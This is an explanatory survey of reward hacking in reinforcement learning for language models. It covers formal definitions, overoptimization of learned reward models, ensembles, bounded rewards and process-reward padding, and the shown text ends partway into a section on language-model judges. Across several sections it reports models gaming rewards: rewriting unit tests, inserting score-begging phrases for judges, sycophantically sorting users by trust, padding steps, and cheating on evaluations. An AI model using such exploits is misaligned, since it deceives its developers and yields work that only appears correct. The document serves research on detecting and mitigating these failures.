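# Reward hacking in reinforcement learning for language models: where it enters the training pipeline and how to spot it in a paper

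## What reward hacking is and how language models are trained with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a numerical score called a reward, and training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use this method to turn a language model that only continues text into an assistant, a mathematics problem solver or a coding agent. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the score but the work gets no better, or gets worse. This can happen because the score rarely measures exactly what the developers want.

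OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known early case, an agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI used those points as the reward, assuming that they would reflect the aim of finishing. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players without finishing the course. Language models trained on automatic checks (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR) do something similar. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) cites experiments in which models that should have inferred a general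 rule from labelled examples instead listed the label of each example. The checker accepted the list because it tested only those examples.

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, use that term for a notion broader than reward hacking, namely behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of their examples, a robot arm was meant to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward was based on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the red block over instead. Krakovna and colleagues attribute the fault to the specification rather than the learning algorithm, and they add that a better algorithm may find a more intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss. Specification gaming can also happen without any training, as when a pupil copies a classmate's homework.

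Reward hacking is narrower. It involves a policy and two measures of what the policy does. The policy is the model under training, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The proxy reward is the score that training maximizes. The true reward is how well a response does what the designers intended. Researchers usually can't measure this directly, so experiments use a stronger stand-in called the gold reward. A policy hacks its reward when the proxy reward rises while the true reward stops improving or falls. The behaviour that earns the undeserved score, such as circling in the lagoon, is called an exploit.

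### The formal definition

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ for the proxy reward that a policy $\pi$ earns on average, and $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ for its average true reward. The proxy is hackable if the set of policies under consideration contains two, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi).$$

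Their illustration is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic scores 1, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 although it is worth 2, so the proxy is hackable. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, provided that the robot either cleans a room or leaves it alone. If the robot may act at random, this proxy is hackable too, because cleaning only the attic scores 1 and is worth 1, while always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic half the time scores 0.5 but is worth 1.5.

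Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If the set of policies includes all random ones, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank every policy exactly as the true reward does and those that give every policy the same score. The simplest version of the argument starts with one policy that is best under both rewards and another that is worst under both. A blend of the two follows the best policy with some probability and the worst otherwise. As that probability rises from 0 to 1, both returns rise, so any other policy ties with some blend on the proxy and with some blend on the true reward. If those are different blends, a blend halfway between them beats the policy on one reward and loses to it on the other, which makes the pair of rewards hackable. If they are always the same blend, the two rewards rank all policies alike. For finite lists of policies, a useful unhackable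 proxy does exist, subject to a small technical condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added to the original theorem.

A language model samples its responses, so it resembles the robot that acts at random. The theorem does not strictly cover language models, because one network cannot express every distribution over responses, but a designer hoping for an unhackable proxy would need a reason to think this restriction helps.

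The theorem does not establish whether a given training run will go wrong. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition covers any pair of policies, including pairs that training would never reach. For example, a robot that solved climate change instead of washing the dishes would get a low proxy reward and a high true reward, but nobody expects training to produce one.

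Moya and colleagues supply the missing condition for a single run with a checker that accepts or rejects. Let $p$ be the share of responses that the checker accepts, and $q$ the share of accepted responses that are wrong; such a response is an accepted error. If the checker never turns away a correct answer, correct responses make up $p(1-q)$ of the total. In an idealized, smooth training run, the reward rises while correctness falls over some stretch exactly when, at some moment,

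$$p\,\dot{q} > (1-q)\,\dot{p},$$

where a dot means rate of change. The left side is the correctness that the policy loses as accepted responses shift towards errors, and the right side is what it gains as acceptance rises. Suppose acceptance goes from 50 to 60 percent. If the wrong share of accepted responses goes from 10 to 30 percent, correct responses fall from 45 to 42 percent of the total, and the run has hacked its reward. If the wrong share reaches only 20 percent, correct responses rise to 48 percent, even though accepted errors have more than doubled, from 5 to 12 percent. A run can therefore teach an exploit and still improve the model on balance.

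Some researchers find the definition of Skalse and colleagues too strict to be useful, since practically every proxy fails it. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) propose a different one. They require that the proxy correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, for instance the model before reinforcement learning. Hacking then occurs when optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. This definition excludes scores that never tracked the goal, and it does not count a run as hacking if the final output is mediocre but still better than the base policy's. Suppose the true reward climbs from 40 to 60 percent and then falls to 50 while the proxy keeps rising. The two rewards are a hackable pair under the definition of Skalse and colleagues, but no hacking has occurred under that of Laidlaw and colleagues. A paper that reports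 only the first and last checkpoints would not show the fall.

### Failures that look similar

An arithmetic error that earns no reward is an ordinary mistake rather than reward hacking. Even an error that the grader accepts can be an accident, as when a wrong derivation happens to reach the right number. It becomes part of a hack when training rewards it and it grows more common. A capability failure scores low on both the proxy and the intended task. For example, a boat that cannot steer and hits no targets does badly on both. Reward hacking requires a good proxy score, so poor output alone is weak evidence for it.

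*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) defines hacking separately for each of its training environments because reasonable people could disagree about whether many strategies count as hacking. One environment concerns sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. A broad definition includes any sycophancy that serves something other than the truth, while a narrow one includes only sorting users by how trusting they are and then answering each group differently. Under the narrow definition, the models' written reasoning disclosed the hack far less often.

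Writers disagree about how to classify tampering with the reward channel, which means interfering with the process that produces the score. Krakovna and colleagues list it as a separate challenge. Skalse and colleagues treat it as a special case of reward hacking and call the distinction imprecise, since a reward function could in principle penalize tampering whenever its effects are visible in the environment. The two are certainly close for a coding agent. Writing code that handles only the tested inputs exploits a weak test, while editing the test file tampers with it, but the agent may be able to do either with a small edit in the same directory.

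Many people also say "reward hacking" when a finished model cheats on a task a user gives it. The post *Confusion around the term reward hacking* separates this "task gaming" from the exploitation of a faulty training reward, and shows that either can occur alone. For example, a policy may learn to overuse the word "genuinely" because the reward model scores it highly, which involves no cheating. Training on documents about reward hacking can also lead a model to cheat, even if no reward was faulty. In *steve2152's Shortform*, Byrnes likewise objects to calling the lying and cheating of OpenAI's model o3 "reward hacking", and would keep the term for cases where a model earns high reward in training through unwanted strategies. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, uses the term in the looser sense but notes that a model receives no reward for its evaluation scores. It interprets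 cheating in evaluations as a sign that the model learned to cheat in training.

Some evidence fits METR's reading. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3 used exploits in 0.6 percent of cases on one benchmark, while R1-Zero, a sibling model tuned with reinforcement learning, used them in 13.9 percent. The paper describes this result as suggestive, which seems right for a single model family. "Specification gaming" is the safer term for a finished model's cheating until someone has examined how the model was trained.

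### The training loop

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes several differences between classical reinforcement learning and the kind used for language models. A classical agent learning to play a game starts with random behaviour and takes many small actions, each of which changes its situation. A language model starts with everything it learned in pretraining, and in the standard setup its whole response to a prompt counts as one action, with one reward at the end. The setup is closer to the classical one when the model is an agent that uses tools over many turns.

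The loop begins when the trainer draws a prompt from a dataset. The policy then produces one or more rollouts, each a sampled attempt at the task, including any tool calls and the environment's responses. A reward model, a judge or a verifier then gives each rollout a proxy reward.

Next the trainer computes each rollout's advantage, which is how far its score is above or below a baseline. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common method, the baseline is the average score of several rollouts of the same prompt. If one rollout in four scores 1 and the others score 0, the average is 0.25, so the successful rollout is 0.75 above the baseline and the others are 0.25 below it. The update adjusts the network's weights to make rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to the size of the advantage. The loop then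 repeats with the updated policy. The update doesn't depend on why a rollout scored well, so a lucky guess counts as much as a sound derivation with the same advantage.

Many trainers also penalize the policy for moving away from a reference policy, a fixed model that is usually the starting checkpoint. The full objective is then

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

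- $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, which training changes, and $J(\theta)$ for the quantity that training tries to make as large as possible.
- $x$ is a prompt from the dataset $D$, and $y$ is a response that the policy $\pi_\theta$ samples for it.
- $r(x,y)$ is the proxy reward for that response. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ takes an average, over prompts on the outside and over sampled responses on the inside.
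- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures in units called nats how far the policy has moved from it. It is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$.
- $\beta$ is a weight that the trainer chooses. A large value holds the policy close to the reference, and zero removes the penalty.

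This formula does not include the true reward. The KL term only penalizes distance from the reference policy, so training can still favor an exploit if the added reward exceeds the penalty. Suppose the reference policy produces some exploit once in a thousand responses and training raises this to one in two, with nothing else changed. The divergence is then about 2.8 nats. If the exploit lifts the average reward by 0.3, the penalty outweighs the gain only when $\beta$ exceeds roughly 0.11. Some recent work omits the KL term. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) mainly sets $\beta$ to zero, and *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists the teams behind the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models among those that leave it out.

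### Human feedback and verifiable rewards

The two main families of training differ in where the reward $r(x,y)$ comes from. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to give the preferred response a higher score. They then train the policy against that network. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program called a verifier replaces the reward model. It checks an answer against a known solution, or runs code against tests, and typically returns 1 or 0. Language-model judges fall between these families. A model grades the response, sometimes using a reference answer or written criteria.

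RLHF can score any text, including a poem or a piece of advice, but its score is a prediction of human preferences and may be wrong for text unlike any in the comparisons. RLVR doesn't use a learned model of those preferences. According to *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), developers replaced the reward model partly to try to prevent hacking, but this restricted training to tasks with good, easily checked reference answers. It prevents hacking only to the extent that the check covers the task, as the label-listing models show. Using judges widens the range of tasks again, but judges make errors of their own. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) cites findings that appending a word such as "Solution", or even a single colon, can earn a high score regardless of the answer's quality.

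Real pipelines combine these methods. According to Lambert, InstructGPT, OpenAI's early RLHF model, used 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. Tülu 3, an open recipe from the research institute Ai2, added a small RLVR stage on about 10,000 prompts after instruction and preference training. DeepSeek R1's training ran RLVR on reasoning problems until performance levelled off, sampled from the resulting model to build a dataset of about 800,000 examples for ordinary fine-tuning, and finished with a stage that combined verifiers and reward models. An exploit from an early stage could survive such a pipeline if the filters on the sampled data don't remove it. Recipes since then have used rapidly increasing amounts of computing power for reinforcement learning, which gives a policy more opportunity to find flaws in how it is scored.

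### Causes and points of entry

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, attribute reward hacking to three interacting forces. Objective compression reduces many human criteria to one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated one may receive the same score. Optimization amplification is the pressure of training, which moves the policy towards whichever of the equally scored behaviours is easier to produce. Evaluator–policy co-adaptation occurs when the evaluator and the policy change in response to each other and end up with the same blind spots.

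This is one way to divide the subject, and how much each part matters depends on the setting. Co-adaptation explains little when the verifier never changes, and Moya and colleagues derive a growing share of accepted errors with a fixed verifier. Wang and colleagues also call reward hacking an inevitable consequence of optimizing under such compression, but the theorem on hackable pairs doesn't support a claim that strong. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) sorts by location instead, separating loopholes in the prompt or environment, such as a leaked answer, from loopholes in the reward model or verifier. Location is more practical for someone inspecting a training run, because each part of the loop gives the policy something different to exploit.

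| Part of the pipeline | What the policy can influence | A typical exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout | Tool calls, files and anything else within reach during the attempt | Rewriting a unit test so that it always passes (Wang and colleagues) |
| Reward model | Length, tone and layout of the response | Padding an answer with repeated statements (Wang and colleagues) |
| Judge | Every word that the judge reads | Inserting "this response deserves a high score" (*Confusion around the term reward hacking*) |
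| Verifier | The answer or code that it submits | Returning an object that counts as equal to anything (*Confusion around the term reward hacking*) |
| KL penalty | Its own probabilities, and so its distance from the reference policy | Favouring an exploit that the reference policy already produces fairly often, which costs little divergence |
| Policy update | Which rollouts exist to learn from | Sampling a rare accepted error that earns a large advantage and so becomes more common |

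## Learned reward models: how a score trained on preferences gets overoptimized

The reward model in RLHF is usually a language model with an added output layer that produces a single number. Training the policy to raise that number moves it towards responses unlike those in the human comparisons, and the reward model's errors are most harmful on these unfamiliar responses.

### Fitting a score to comparisons

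Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that explains comparisons by hidden scores. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, a lead of 1 point gives 73 percent, and a lead of 3 points gives 95 percent. Training looks for the network weights $\phi$ that make the recorded choices most probable, which means minimizing the loss

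$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $y_w$ is the response that the rater preferred and $y_l$ the one that the rater rejected. A pair adds 0.13 to the loss if the network puts the preferred response 2 points ahead, and 2.13 if it puts it 2 points behind, so wrongly ranked pairs drive most of the learning.

This formula depends only on the differences between scores. Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the result, so a score of 5 has no meaning on its own. The loss covers only the responses in the dataset, and many scoring functions can fit those equally well but give different scores to other responses.

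Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how much reward models trained on the same data disagree. They pretrained five language models of each size, differing only in random seed, and fine-tuned each five times on the same data, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. On held-out comparisons of summaries, the largest models averaged 71.4 percent accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 sampled summaries, they chose differently more than half the time. Their rankings diverged further as reinforcement learning changed the policy. So if a paper reports only a reward model's held-out accuracy, readers can't tell how the model scores the responses the policy will produce during training.

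### The overoptimization curve

Tracking true reward through a training run would take a very large number of human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90 percent of those labels and kept the rest as a test set. They then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and recorded the gold score as optimization proceeded.

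They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the policy's weights. In both cases the gold score first rose and later fell while the proxy score went on rising. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

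$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how fast the gains shrink. Both differ between the two methods. This $\beta$ is a fitted number, unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty in the training objective. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, about 6 nats, and then found that it held up to $n = 60{,}000$, about 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

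The peak for reinforcement learning lies where the slope is zero:

$$\frac{dR_{\text{RL}}}{dd} = \alpha - \beta \log d - \beta = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d^*) = \beta d^*.$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, for example, the gold score peaks at $d^* = e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5, which is a divergence of about 20 nats. The gain over the starting score there is about 1.8. At 100 nats the gain has shrunk to 0.8. At about 148 nats, where $\log d = \alpha/\beta$, the gain is zero, and further training makes the policy worse than it was at the start. For best-of-$n$, the same derivation gives a peak at $d^* = \alpha/(2\beta)$.

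Because $\alpha/\beta$ is in an exponent, a modest change in the reward model moves the peak a long way. If $\beta$ falls from 0.4 to 0.3, the peak moves from 20 to 106 nats and the gain there rises from 1.8 to 3.1. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models had a lower $\beta$ and almost the same $\alpha$ in reinforcement learning, which is roughly why size helps. The best stopping point is also hard to forecast, since a 25 percent error in $\beta$ can make the forecast wrong by a factor of five.

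More comparisons also raised the gold score, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but repeating the same ones four times did not. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than the one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. Adding a KL penalty only had the same effect as stopping training early.

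Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same gain, so a KL figure from one method is a poor guide to the other. The two methods looked much more alike in plots of gold score against proxy score.

The curve also appears when there is no separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) and its relatives train the policy directly on the comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters with three such methods and used GPT-4's judgments in place of a gold score. Performance rose and then fell as KL divergence increased, and the formula for reinforcement learning fitted this curve well. Runs with a loose KL constraint often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data.

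### Noise and errors far from the data

Two kinds of error can separate the proxy from the gold score. One is noise. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward $X$ plus an independent error $Z$, and both follow a normal distribution. Selecting responses with a high proxy score then selects partly for high $X$ and partly for lucky $Z$. Each extra point of proxy score brings on average

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

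points of gold reward. If the two variances are equal, half of every apparent gain is real. Noise of this kind slows improvement but can't reverse it, because the fraction is always positive. Heavy-tailed noise, in which extreme errors are common, can behave worse.

The other kind of error comes from responses unlike the training data. In the comparisons, longer answers may nearly always be better, so the reward model learns to give them higher scores. The policy then writes answers longer than any in the dataset, at lengths where extra text is useless or harmful, and the gold score can fall while the proxy score rises. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the $\beta$ term, and therefore the fall in gold score, to such errors, and part of the shortfall in $\alpha$ to noise. This is an interpretation of the curves, since they did not vary the two kinds of error separately. Averaging or extra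 labels can reduce noise, but reducing the other kind of error requires comparisons of responses that the policy has started to produce.

### How much optimization the comparisons support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of preference dataset size. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one in which the gold reward a policy can gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL budget in nats.

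Their derivation treats the gold rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt, the gain $\Delta$ of any policy satisfies

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The $\log M$ part arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses and give no information about any others. The best of $N$ normal draws lies about $\sqrt{2\log N}$ standard deviations above the mean, so even with perfect use of the comparisons, the gain grows only slowly with $M$. The $K$ part holds however good the data are, because a policy within $K$ nats of its starting point can shift only a limited amount of probability towards the best responses.

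To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They increased $M$ from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold gain that best-of-$n$ reached on 128 new prompts, with $n$ up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2 percent of the variation, compared with 99.0 percent for $\log M$, 80.3 percent for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1 percent for $M$. The evidence for logarithmic growth is therefore strong, but the evidence for the square root is weaker and comes mainly from the larger proxies. When the researchers added random noise that changed a third of the labels, the formula still explained about 95 percent of the variation.

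The formula implies that the KL budget should grow in step with $\log(pM)$, so ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats. The policy misses available gains if the budget is too small, and optimizes against parts of the score that the comparisons do not support if it is too large. If every response were relevant to every prompt, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the ceiling on the gain by about 11 percent.

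The rule shows which way to adjust the divergence budget, but not what value to choose. Nobody knows $p$ for a real dataset, and the experiments tested the height of the peak, not the divergence at which it occurs. They also used only best-of-$n$ and a reweighting of sampled responses, with no reinforcement learning and no human labels. Reinforcement learning uses much more divergence for the same gain, so a budget of exactly $\log M$ nats would probably stop a reinforcement learning run far too early.

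### Length, lists and agreement

Eisenstein and colleagues examined how policies raised their scores. After training for helpfulness, about half of the answers contained lists, although only about 8 percent of answers in the preference data did and raters had not favoured them. Training on summary preferences doubled both the length of summaries and the longest stretch of text copied from the source, although raters had only slightly preferred longer summaries and copying. Training for factual consistency made summaries shorter and left fewer numbers in them, since a vague sentence is less likely to contradict the source. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, add excessive caution to the patterns that reward models score highly.

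Corrections for length have had mixed results. Rafailov and colleagues added a length penalty to DPO and found that it changed the balance between quality and divergence, but performance still peaked and then fell. ODIN trains a reward model with two outputs, one of which absorbs the effect of length, and uses only the other as the reward. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested ODIN on a 2-billion-parameter model. The policy's answers became four times as long as the starting model's and won none of the comparisons against them. This is only one setup, but it shows that a reward model can still favour long answers after a correction for length.

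Agreement with the user is harder to detect with this kind of experiment. If raters prefer answers that confirm what they already believe, a reward model that scores agreement highly predicts their ratings correctly. A gold model built from similar ratings would also score agreement highly, so no gap would open between the two scores. Gao and colleagues name this mismatch between labels and what people really want as the main thing their setup leaves out. Fu and colleagues cite evidence that RLHF can make incorrect responses more convincing, which would also mislead raters. Finding such exploits requires a check that does not depend on ratings, such as comparing answers with known facts.

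### Averaging several reward models

Combining the scores of several reward models should cancel some of their errors if the models make different mistakes. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested this with synthetic labels and found that ensembles helped. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and were less optimistic. When they used their largest reward models to select summaries, the summaries chosen by an ensemble of five models from different pretraining runs beat the starting policy's 90 percent of the time, compared with 87.3 percent for an ensemble of five that differed only in fine-tuning and 85.3 percent for a single model.

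In reinforcement learning, the ensembles with separate pretraining also delayed overoptimization the most, but how well they appeared to do depended on the evaluator. Measured hacking was lower when the evaluator was a larger reward model trained on the same preferences than when it was PaLM 2, a general language model that had not seen those preferences. An evaluator that shares training data with the reward model can make the same mistakes.

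None of the ensembles prevented the lists, the long summaries or the missing numbers, because every member scored these features highly. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains this limit mathematically. If the members' errors are independent and average to zero, the gap between the gold reward and its best attainable value shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ members, so halving the gap takes four times as many members. If the members share a bias, adding more of them only makes the policy fit that bias more exactly.

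*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar result with language models as evaluators. Using several evaluators instead of one made the reward smoother, but after an initial improvement the policy's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising. Ensembles are therefore a reasonable defence against accidental errors but a weak one against features that all the models have learned to favour, and they require running several models.

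### Retraining on fresh rollouts

Errors far from the training data should shrink if developers keep collecting comparisons of the policy's latest responses and retraining the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies for $k$ such rounds, assuming that the coefficients stay constant and that the distances $d$ add up:

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta \log k).$$

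The distance to the peak and the best attainable gain then both grow by a factor of $k$. In the illustration above, four rounds would raise the best gain from 1.8 to 7.2. The researchers expected this scaling to hold only up to some number of rounds.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with small models: a 410-million-parameter policy, reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Retraining helped. Beyond about 200 nats, the first round's policies fell to negative gold scores, while the fourth round's stayed above zero. But the improvement levelled off after about three rounds, and every variant still showed some overoptimization.

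Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones. Restarting the policy from its original checkpoint each round was the most reliable choice. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the previous round's policy, which is closer to what the formula assumes, early damage persisted, and the average gold score did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. A new reward model could not repair a policy that had already lost much of its variety. Combining the reward models from successive rounds added little at 70 million parameters but came close to the best variant at 160 million. It is not known whether any of these results hold for models hundreds of times larger, with human raters instead of a gold model.

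### Limiting how high the reward can go

Another approach keeps the reward model unchanged but changes how its score enters training. Fu and colleagues subtract the score of a reference response and pass the difference through the function $\sigma$ from the Bradley–Terry model. The result is the reward model's estimate of the probability that the new response beats the reference, so it can't exceed 1. A lead of 1 point gives a reward of 0.73 and a lead of 5 points gives 0.993, so going from 5 to 10 adds less than 0.007. The policy therefore gains little from the extreme scores where the reward model is least reliable.

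They compared this bounded reward with unmodified training and seven other remedies, training a 2-billion-parameter model with PPO (proximal policy optimization). Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, compared the results with those of the starting model, with a correction for length. Unmodified training won 0.1 percent of these comparisons and the bounded reward won 70.8 percent. Rescaling scores to between the lowest and highest seen so far won 67.0 percent, and averaging the weights of several reward models won 60.7 percent. Clipping scores to within one standard deviation of their running average won none, perhaps because that limit rises as the scores do.

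The benefit was smaller under GRPO. PPO trains an additional network, the critic, to predict rewards, and very large rewards make the critic unstable. GRPO has no critic, so part of the benefit under PPO probably came from steadier training rather than from a better reward. For a given reference response, the bounded reward also keeps the reward model's ranking, so if the reward model scores a padded answer above a concise one, the padded answer still gets a higher reward.

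### Rewarding each step

Some reward models, called process reward models, score each step of a solution instead of the whole response. The step scores show where a long derivation went wrong, which a single reward at the end cannot do. But if training adds up these scores, the policy can hack the reward by writing more steps.

*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; a different team from the one behind the overoptimization curves) reports this happening in mathematics training. The policy learned to append steps containing only a single word or an emoji. The reward model gave these steps low but positive scores, between 0.12 and 0.20 in one example. A correct answer received 5 points, so about 34 such steps at 0.15 each added up to more reward than solving the problem.

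They tried two remedies. "Clip" subtracts a threshold from each step's score and caps the result at zero, so an extra step can never add reward. "Delta" gives each step its own score minus the next step's. When these differences are added up, everything cancels except the first step's score, however many steps follow. The table shows the accuracy on the MATH benchmark of a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

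| Reward used in training | Accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.9 |
| Correct answer only | 30.6 |
| Correct answer and summed step scores | 11.2 (after one pass through the data) |
| Correct answer and step scores with Clip | 30.3 |
| Correct answer and step scores with Delta | 30.7 |
| Correct answer and step scores with both | 31.4 |

The remedies removed the damage, but the step scores then added less than one point to what checking the answer achieved alone.

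Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, replaced the sum of step scores with the minimum, so that a solution scores only as high as its worst step. With summed scores, training collapsed after 25 updates, as the policy learned to write steps that planned a solution without carrying it out. With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 updates. At about update 270, the policy found another exploit, answering with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. Leaving out steps can never lower the minimum, and the reward model scored each step without taking into account whether anything followed it. This exploit appeared in every run that relied on step scores alone.

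Adding known answers for a tenth of the problems prevented the collapse. It also gave the best average accuracy over five benchmarks, 53.3 percent, compared with 49.3 for step scores alone and 48.3 for known answers alone. Nearly all of that advantage comes from AMC23, where accuracy was 82.5 percent instead of 60. On the other four benchmarks, the three methods averaged 46.0, 45.4 and 45.3 percent. The results therefore support mixing in known answers more because it stabilizes training than because it improves final scores.

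Later work treats padding as an expected problem. The reward in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) deducts 0.3 when a solution repeats itself without reaching the exact answer, because policies tend to repeat early steps that earn partial credit. Agents that use tools can also pad their work with actions. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), a video-editing agent earned process rewards for behaviour such as inspecting footage and reflecting. After update 30, those rewards kept rising while the reward for finished work fell, because the agent kept gathering evidence and often stopped before committing to a result. Reducing the weight of the process reward to zero between updates 20 and 30 mitigated the problem. With this change, the agent averaged 0.568 on the first three types of task, compared with 0.559 when trained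 on outcomes alone.

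## Language-model judges and rubrics as the source of reward

A language-model judge takes its standards from written instructions rather than from the thousands of comparisons used to train a reward model, so developers can adapt it to a new task by changing its prompt. But the prompt also contains the response to be graded, so the policy writes part of the judge's input.

### What the judge reads

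In one common set-up, the judge receives a question, a reference answer and a response, and decides whether the response agrees with the reference. The reward is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no. This set-up suits questions whose answers can take too many forms for a program to match.

If there is no reference answer, as with an essay, the judge can score the response directly, using the user's request and some general rules. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used whole-number scores from 0 to 9. For a finer reward, they averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge assigned to it. A judge that puts 60 percent on a 7 and 40 percent on an 8 gives a reward of 7.4. They also tried a judge that compares pairs of responses to the same prompt, and rewarded each response by its share of wins. The number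 of comparisons grows with the square of the number of responses per prompt, and training took about six times as long.

A rubric divides the judgement into separate criteria. Criterion $k$ has a weight $w_k$, which is positive for something desirable and negative for something undesirable. The judge returns $g_k = 1$ if the criterion holds for the response and 0 if it doesn't. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine these verdicts into a reward between 0 and 1:

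$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}.$$

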